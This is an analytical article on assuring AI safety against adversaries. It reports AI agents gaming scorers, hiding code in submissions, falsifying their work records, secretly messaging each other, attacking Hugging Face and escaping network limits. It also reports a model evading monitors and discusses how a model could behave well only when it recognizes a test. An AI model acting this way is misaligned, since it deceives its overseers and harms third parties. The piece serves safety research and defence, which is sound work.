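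Imperfect recognition of tests would also make Singh's strategy hard to carry out. Suppose a model attacks whenever its inputs look like real use, succeeds half the time, and mistakes 5% of tests for real use. In 3,000 tests it would cause about 75 harmful events, and no evaluator would certify it. To have an even chance of a clean record, it could mistake only about one test in 2,200 for real use.

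A more cautious model could do what Volkswagen's software did and treat everything as a test until something ruled that out. It might wait for a reference to news that broke after the tests had ended. If 1% of real requests contained such a clue and no test did, the model would have only ten opportunities in 1,000 uses, and the expected excess would fall from 466 to about five. Realistic tests are therefore worth a great deal, even though they don't close the gap. (A model that handles a billion requests would still have ten million opportunities.)

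Whether anyone can revoke the certificate depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor it and switch it off, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

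This matters less for a monitor that checks only actions, not reasoning, as Singh's does. Forkast reports that Astra's misbehaviour is easier to detect from its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol's was.

### Attacking the scorer

A model can also spoil a test by getting a good score without doing the task. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

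The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Each interval describes the uncertainty under one scoring rule, and the choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Running more tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals, but METR would still have to choose a rule. Its usual method is reasonable for measuring honest work. But using it to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous may understate the danger, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. METR instead relied on other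 benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

Prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so the high rate is not a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could classify only the cheating it detected, so an undetected cheat counts as a success under all three rules.

A much more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to message each other. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together to find ways to fool the automated scorer, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.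 METR thinks they did this mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The test was supposed to measure what the agents could do inside a closed environment, but it caused harm outside that environment. The agents also believed, incorrectly, that the scorer would read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. METR found only small-scale falsification, but the problem applies to any monitor that relies on records the monitored system can alter.

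METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and its data didn't include all of the activity. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it mentioned every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

The incident is poor evidence that current models follow Singh's strategy. An adversary waiting for a certificate would have followed the rules during the evaluation, but these agents broke them, apparently to get a better score.

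### Deception and rewarded shortcuts

A system might behave well in a test because it has a plan for afterwards. It might also exploit gaps in the test without such a plan, because its training rewarded high scores regardless of how it got them.

The engine tests show that this takes little planning. A program that tunes an engine automatically might gain points for saving fuel anywhere but lose points for nitrogen oxides only where the official test measures them. It would then keep the emission controls working at the speeds and temperatures the test covers and turn them down elsewhere. This extreme form of tuning against a test set would produce a defeat device, even though nobody wrote code to detect the test.

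General Motors produced something similar in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. To prevent stalling, the engine used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which raised carbon monoxide above the legal limit. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, so their tests missed the excess, whatever the engineers intended. Contag and colleagues class this as a defeat device. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

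The system's motive affects what testers should expect to see and how they should respond, though it doesn't matter for a claim about residual risk. A system that has learned shortcuts will usually take them during tests too, so testers can find the gaps, close them and stop rewarding the behaviour. If the system is hiding something, penalizing the misbehaviour that testers can see may teach it to hide better. For this reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models on what their chains of thought reveal.

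Most of the published evidence from ordinary use fits the shortcut explanation better. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness and to the assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 found attempts to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and these were aimed at finishing the user's task. (Like METR's cheating rate, this figure includes only what the monitoring caught.)

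The two explanations can overlap. An agent that falsifies its records to get a better score is deceiving someone, even if its only goal is the score. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and oversight gaming for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was supposed to show. Neither definition requires a hidden long-term goal. METR also mentions an incident, reported by OpenAI, in which a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

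In June, METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released in September, misbehaves much less in OpenAI's tests. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

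The zero could have arisen because Astra learned to respect limits or because it became better at recognizing when someone is checking. OpenAI has some evidence for real improvement, including tests it built after training had finished and a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails some tests. In another evaluation, it tried to get around a barrier such as an access-denied message in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is probably not hiding all its misbehaviour, since it would presumably have hidden this too. But the 19% is no evidence against the possibility that it is hiding only the behaviour most likely to stop its release.

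## Which claims hold against an adversary

An adversary that behaves well only during tests needs to know when someone is checking. Defenders can withhold that information by checking at random and in secret. The probability of a check then comes from the defenders' random choices, as with a randomly generated cryptographic key, and the adversary can't change it by choosing different scenarios.

### Secret random inspection

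Suppose an AI agent makes thousands of payments a week for a bank. An auditor examines a random 5% of them, and the agent can't tell which. If it makes $k$ fraudulent payments, the probability that all of them escape examination is

$$(1-0.05)^k$$

If an auditor examines each payment with an independent 5% chance, the probability that she misses all 60 of an agent's fraudulent payments is about 4.6%. The rule of three also links 60 cases to a 5% rate, since 3/0.05 is 60, but it relies on the assumption that the tests resemble later use. The auditor doesn't need that assumption, because each payment has a 5% chance of examination whatever the agent's reasons for choosing it.

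A single fraudulent payment, however, has a 95% chance of going undetected. The audit therefore protects the bank much better against steady theft than against one payment that empties an account. To catch a single fraud 95% of the time, the auditor would have to examine 95% of payments.

Punishment helps if the adversary has something to lose. If each undetected fraud earns a human thief $1,000, a 5% audit makes fraud unprofitable once getting caught costs him more than $19,000. Whether a similar threat would influence an AI agent depends on what the agent is optimizing for, which its operators may not know.

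The auditor must also recognize the fraudulent payments she examines. If she misses half of them, the probability that all 60 frauds go undetected rises from 4.6% to 22%. The selection must also stay secret until it is too late for the agent to react. If the bank's software holds selected payments for a few seconds, an agent that can cancel its own payments will notice the delay and cancel the fraudulent ones.

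This kind of inspection would have raised suspicion about Volkswagen's diesels after a few readings from each model. A sensor beside a motorway can measure a passing car's exhaust without running a test profile that the engine software could detect.

The auditor can improve her odds of catching rare, serious acts by inspecting some payments more often than others. If 1% of payments are large enough to do lasting damage, she can examine all of those and 4% of the rest for about the same total work. An agent that splits one large theft into 100 small ones then has a 1.7% chance of escaping. But she has to know which payments can do lasting damage. A one-cent payment might carry a message that hijacks another bank's agent, and she would probably miss it because she examines only 4% of small payments.

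### Certificates for every small change

Some worst-case claims cover every input within a stated distance of a known one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to make such a claim for large image classifiers, which attackers can often fool with changes too small for people to notice.

Their method adds random noise to a picture many times and asks the classifier to label each noisy copy. The most common label becomes the answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every altered picture within a distance

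$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. To measure the distance between two pictures, square the change in every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), add up the squares and take the square root. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is

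$$R = 0.25\times(2.33+2.33)\approx1.16$$

Thinking of the noisy copies as a cloud around the picture shows where the formula comes from. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance of 0.5, the cloud also moves by 0.5, and most of it still overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the attacker moves the picture directly away from the region where the classifier gives the right label, and the share of copies with that label falls only from 99% to about 91%. At a distance of 1.16, the worst-case share is 50%, so the runner-up label can be just as common and the guarantee no longer holds.

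This argument makes no assumption about how the attacker searches. The defender must estimate $p_A$ by sampling, but she draws the noise herself, so the statistics are sound. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all the copies get the same label, the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ can't exceed about 1.9. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify.

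In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by first cleaning the noisy copies with an image-generating model. But both percentages are averages over ordinary photographs, and an attacker who can choose the photograph as well as the change will start with one of the remaining 29%.

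The permitted changes are also very small. A typical ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A change at a distance of 0.5, spread evenly over all these values, moves each one by about a third of one step on the usual 255-step scale. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value by half the full range is at a distance of 43, far outside a radius of 1.16. The certificate remains true, but it doesn't guarantee that a car will correctly classify a stop sign with such a sticker on it.

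A similar approach works for some attacks on language models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers who hide a harmful request by adding meaningless text to it. Its filter checks the whole message and every version with up to, say, 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) removed from the end. If any version looks harmful, the filter rejects the message. An attacker who appends up to 20 tokens therefore can't hide a request that the filter would have recognized as harmful without them, because one of the 21 versions is the original request.

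If the attacker may insert the 20 tokens anywhere in a message, bringing its length to 100 tokens, the filter has to check more than $10^{20}$ versions. The guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker who rephrases the request, because he isn't adding text to something the filter recognizes.

### Proof and specification

Formal verification is a more ambitious approach, in which engineers write down exactly what a program must do and then prove, usually with a computer checking each step, that it does so for every possible input. Researchers have done this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The proof doesn't depend on how inputs are distributed, so an attacker who searches for an input that violates the specification won't find one.

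He will look at what the proof leaves out. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem, gives a simple way of keeping track of this. List the obligations that a system must satisfy, and call the set of them $\Omega$. Let $P$ be those that someone has proved under stated assumptions, and $V$ those that the system actually violates. If the proofs are sound, then

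$$V \subseteq \Omega\setminus P$$

so every violation is among the unproved obligations. An inconclusive test doesn't move an obligation into $P$. If engineers have proved 950 of 1,000 obligations, any violations are among the other 50, but the proofs don't show whether there are any.

The list may also be wrong or incomplete. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) describes an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had proved years earlier that WPA2's opening exchange kept the encryption key secret. The attack tricks a device into installing the same key again, which resets a counter that must never repeat. The attacker can then decrypt messages without learning the key. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover when a device should install the key.

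Aircraft engineers have had the same trouble without any attacker. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that its systems met their safety requirements. They attribute all the failures to the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers didn't address the danger of a fault in one sensor. The industry achieved its record of checking through code reviews, automated analysis and tests, with very little formal proof.

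The aircraft record comes from natural conditions, so it understates how much a proof that rules out a whole class of programming errors helps against attackers.

For AI models the specification is the harder part. Nobody has written a mathematical definition of "doesn't help anyone to make a weapon" that a computer could check. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers don't understand how a trained model works in any particular case well enough to verify it as they would ordinary software. They discuss Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that aims to combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. They think this covers only three of the eight steps that engineers take for a critical system. It leaves out explicit hazard analysis and checking the requirements, which they consider among the steps most likely to fail.

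### A safety case built on effort

A developer who can't define the harmful inputs can instead estimate how much work it takes to find one, as evaluators do when they rate attacks on smartcards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) applies this idea to an AI assistant that could help someone cause a large-scale disaster. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim here is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less expected harm than some threshold.

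The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to the disaster. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent for each member. The developer would ban a user who made suspicious requests, but banning red team members would slow them down and make the results erratic. So the developer leaves their accounts open and adds the time they would have lost to a ban. A separate team estimates that time by trying to open new accounts.

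These curves show how much effort an attack requires. To convert effort into risk, the developer needs a model of the attackers. Clymer and colleagues assume the attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their model has a curve for how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, and a distribution of how much work novices are willing to do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices a year would attempt an attack, and that 900 would give up after one month and 100 after six. Without the assistant, nobody succeeds in one month and one in a thousand succeeds in six, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year. An assistant without safeguards raises the one-month success rate to one in a thousand and the six-month rate to one in a hundred, which raises the expected number to 1.9 a year.

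Now suppose the red team's results imply that a novice needs three months to get past the safeguards. The assistant no longer helps the 900. The other 100 have three months left to use it, and perhaps three in a thousand of them succeed, so the expected number of attacks is 0.3 a year. The safeguards reduce the added risk from 1.8 attacks a year to 0.2.

If someone publishes a jailbreak that anyone can copy, those three months become minutes. Clymer and colleagues plan for this by having their developer keep the red team working after release, watch social media, and buy jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay. The developer then claims in its safety case that it can fix a growing problem within a month, a figure Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. In their example, a month without working safeguards would add at most about 0.15 attacks.

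The argument uses the red team's hours in place of a fixed distribution of requests, but it still needs estimates of how many novices there are and how long they will keep trying. The developer gets these estimates partly by surveying experts, and they have the weaknesses of any attempt to assign probabilities to attackers. The argument also depends on the claim that red-team members are, on average, more competent than the novices. That is easy to believe when the attacker is one person with $30,000, but it would not be true if the attacker were a government laboratory, which the safety case does not cover.

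### What the hours have shown

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the institute's experts needed to defeat the safeguards on two models released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning a method that works on most or all of the forbidden requests in that field. They needed about ten minutes to find one in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. That is a large improvement, but seven hours is still one working day, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

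Anthropic has published the most detailed record of trials of this kind. It uses programs called Constitutional Classifiers to screen requests to a model, and the model's answers, for material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000, without finding a universal jailbreak.

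Anthropic then opened an updated version to the public for a week in February 2025. It refused far fewer harmless requests. Over 300 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible. If testers found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, about 44% of 3,000-hour tests would find none.

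Later tests found more vulnerabilities. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounty programme in which people attacked the older design and two replacements. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
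|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, after 100 hours |
| The same idea in two stages, at lower cost | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the programme |

The drop from 18.7 to 8.8 is based on few events. If the first two designs had been equally weak, the second would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. There is still a good technical reason to expect an improvement, since some attacks on the older design disguised the answer so that it looked harmless without the question. But a developer who writes "100 hours" in a safety case is relying on one person's own report of how long one jailbreak took.

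Another problem with the 27-hour figure is that it includes only people who succeeded. An average attacker might work much longer and find nothing. But if whoever finds a jailbreak can publish it, the relevant time is that of the fastest finder.

A footnote about the two-stage design is more worrying. It says that experts outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the design, with substantial effort and automated tools, although nobody in the programme did. So when Anthropic published the programme's result, it was true of the participants but already false of attackers in general.

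Anthropic's final design also uses signals from inside the model. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The prototype survived longer than that, and the public version was still broken, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. The final design would refuse only 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original. That rate depends on the natural distribution, as it should, because it measures the inconvenience to ordinary users.

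Even a successful jailbreak may make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions disguised by two of the methods that had worked against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. A safety case could account for this loss, but the difference between the two methods suggests that a determined attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

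### Does human effort bound a better searcher?

If a better searcher did the same things as a person, only faster, a developer could compensate by requiring more hours of red-teaming. A thousand copies of a program that works at human speed would finish 100 hours of search in six minutes, provided that the work divides evenly, so the developer could in principle require a thousand times as many hours.

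But a better searcher may also find flaws that the red team never would. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* has an example that applies here, with two hypothetical systems in which each red-team attempt finds 10% of the flaws on average. In the first system, every flaw would turn up eventually, although some would take a very long time. In the second, each attempt has a 19% chance of finding each flaw in a group that makes up 53% of the total, and no chance of finding the others. After five attempts, the red team will have found about 35% of the flaws in the first system and 34% in the second. With unlimited attempts, these figures rise to 100% and 53%.

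A developer could hardly distinguish these two systems using the early results, and more of the same red-teaming would never help with the second. Someone with a different method could start with the other 47%.

People and programs seem to miss different attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, human participants found attacks in scenarios where an automated search had failed, while Anthropic's two-stage design withstood the bounty hunters but not experts with automated tools. Hours of human testing therefore bound only what people like the testers can do, and only until roughly when better methods appear.

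Developers can respond by using the most capable searcher they have. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their own test environments, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. If the models really try and still fail, the environment probably holds against models of that strength. But a model waiting for a better opportunity would have a reason to fail on purpose, so the test provides the weakest evidence about the systems that evaluators worry about most. The next model may also be stronger than the ones that did the testing.

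Red-teaming of this kind can itself be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In October 2026, three American agencies issued voluntary guidance for companies that train very capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend using such agents as attackers only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems.

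### Limiting what the system can do

The limit on braking in ISO's emergency-brake example works whatever an adversary finds, because it reduces the harm each failure can do. The engineers added it because of manhole covers, but it applies equally when somebody deliberately rolls a drinks can into the road. It doesn't lower the failure rate, which an attacker with enough cans can raise to 100%.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices, and its bank caps the agent's spending at $500 a day. Attackers who deceive the agent by email can't make it lose more than $15,000 in a 30-day month. The company can make that claim without estimating how many attackers there are or how easily they can deceive the agent.

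The limit has to apply to the right quantity. If 10,000 companies use the same agent under the same limit, one effective attack could cost them a total of $5 million in a day. A limit on payments also doesn't stop the agent from sending a customer list to a competitor.

Something outside the agent also has to enforce the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers of critical systems do this with guards, relatively simple devices that keep a system within a region known to be safe. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system measures a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, and acts when one leaves its permitted range. It doesn't need a detailed model of the core. The engineers then need strong evidence for the simple guard rather than for the complicated plant.

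An attacker may target the safeguard itself. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes how Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them while it interfered with the centrifuges' protection system. The system's rules may have been good, but it was applying them to false readings.

Guards that have to make judgements are weaker still. Suppose a checker approves or refuses each of an agent's actions, and its chance of approving a harmful one is at most $\alpha$, whatever has happened before. Over $N$ actions, the chance that it ever approves a harmful one is then at most $N\alpha$, which is 1% for 10,000 actions if $\alpha$ is one in a million. The difficulty is showing that $\alpha$ holds whatever has happened before. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that a low average error rate on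 a fixed test set isn't enough. An agent that learns from each refusal can work towards the actions that the checker gets wrong. A bank that adds up payments and stops at $500 doesn't have this problem, because applying its rule takes no judgement.

OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and behind network barriers. It tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack, but in September 2026 an agent still found a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The newsletter writer thezvi mentions the incident in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The claim that a model can't reach the internet would be very useful if it were true, but to establish it OpenAI has to show that no path out exists, which is a worst-case claim about a large and changing network.

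To make that task smaller, the American guidance advises companies to give an agent only the access it needs for its work, to block every network connection that isn't on a short approved list, and to pay particular attention to any way the agent could copy itself. A reviewer can check a list of ten permitted connections more easily than she can think of every connection that should be forbidden.

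Developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model itself. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists filtering training data as one of five current safeguards, along with others such as monitoring and access control. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen can't reveal the method under any jailbreak. But it might still infer some of the method from general biology or from documents the user supplies, so the developer would have to test for this and would again be estimating how much effort an attack takes.

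Limits also make a system less useful. An agent with no internet access can't book a flight, and a company that needs to pay a $2,000 invoice will soon ask its bank to raise the limit.

### What AI developers now claim

Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards, diversity or defence in depth in any of the AI safety frameworks they examined, which companies and governments had published by early 2025. They found only weak forms of assurance, such as red-teaming, and remedies that adjusted the same model that had failed, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. They accept that the usual method is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, since its developer doesn't know where customers will use it.

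Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that the safety cases AI researchers have proposed mostly claim a model is safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it at release. This is like claiming a plane is safe because it didn't crash in tests. Aircraft makers do run tests, but they also point to the design decisions that make a crash unlikely. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to build the safety argument from the start of development, for instance by changing the training data or method when they foresee a danger.

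This is good advice, and it makes some stronger claims possible, because a developer has to decide early which abilities and connections a system will have. But a careful process doesn't by itself deal with an adversary. Littlewood and Strigini found that good development practice couldn't justify a very low failure rate even for accidents. Feakins and colleagues also note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, so AI developers who copy the safety tradition will learn less about attackers than about faults.

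OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its incidents in the summer of 2026. That September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

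The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists alignment training, containment and monitoring as the three pillars of OpenAI's guidelines. Containment includes access restrictions that could hold against any behaviour, if OpenAI can enforce them. For monitoring, OpenAI recommends live alerts that can pause a run automatically, and records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. Such records would have been useful in July, when agents tried to falsify theirs. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognize a test, and to set levels at which a run may not proceed. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not models in use inside or outside the company.

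OpenAI has partly answered Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism on containment and monitoring. Measuring alignment still relies largely on tests, including worst-case stress tests. In thezvi's summary, developers should also check that their account of the residual risk is complete. He worries about listing dangers this way. Terrorism analysts' lists of attacks have the same weakness. He also doesn't think the whole set of guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an attempt or an intention to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give developers more events to learn from before an attempt succeeds.

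By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It also brought in four outside organisations to complement its safety cases. The four claims that Apollo Research will assess, quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show what such a case now contains. All of them concern subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developer:

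- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about training is close to what Feakins and colleagues ask for. It would hold in any scenario if assessors could establish it, because a model with no tendency to subversion would have no subversion to conceal, but nobody yet has a reliable way to infer a model's goals from its training records. The claim about red-teaming is effort-bounded, and its value depends on who does the red-teaming and for how long. The record of internal use is evidence about ordinary conditions, but a model could wait until later to misbehave. The claim about detectable reasoning supports monitoring, but it has to hold for a model that is trying to conceal its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra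 sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to.

None of these four claims limits the damage if the others are wrong. OpenAI relies on its containment and system controls to do that. The UK's AISI wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that AI capabilities had outpaced several risk management practices, and that some risks now arise during development, before a model reaches any customer.

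Customers have even less evidence to rely on. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a company that makes robots to work beside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The company would need to show that the agent couldn't slip something dangerous into a product. It would naturally start from a safety case for the agent itself, but Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently supply one that customers could build on. Until they do, the company would do better to fit each robot with a separate device that limits its speed and force and that the agent's code can't change.
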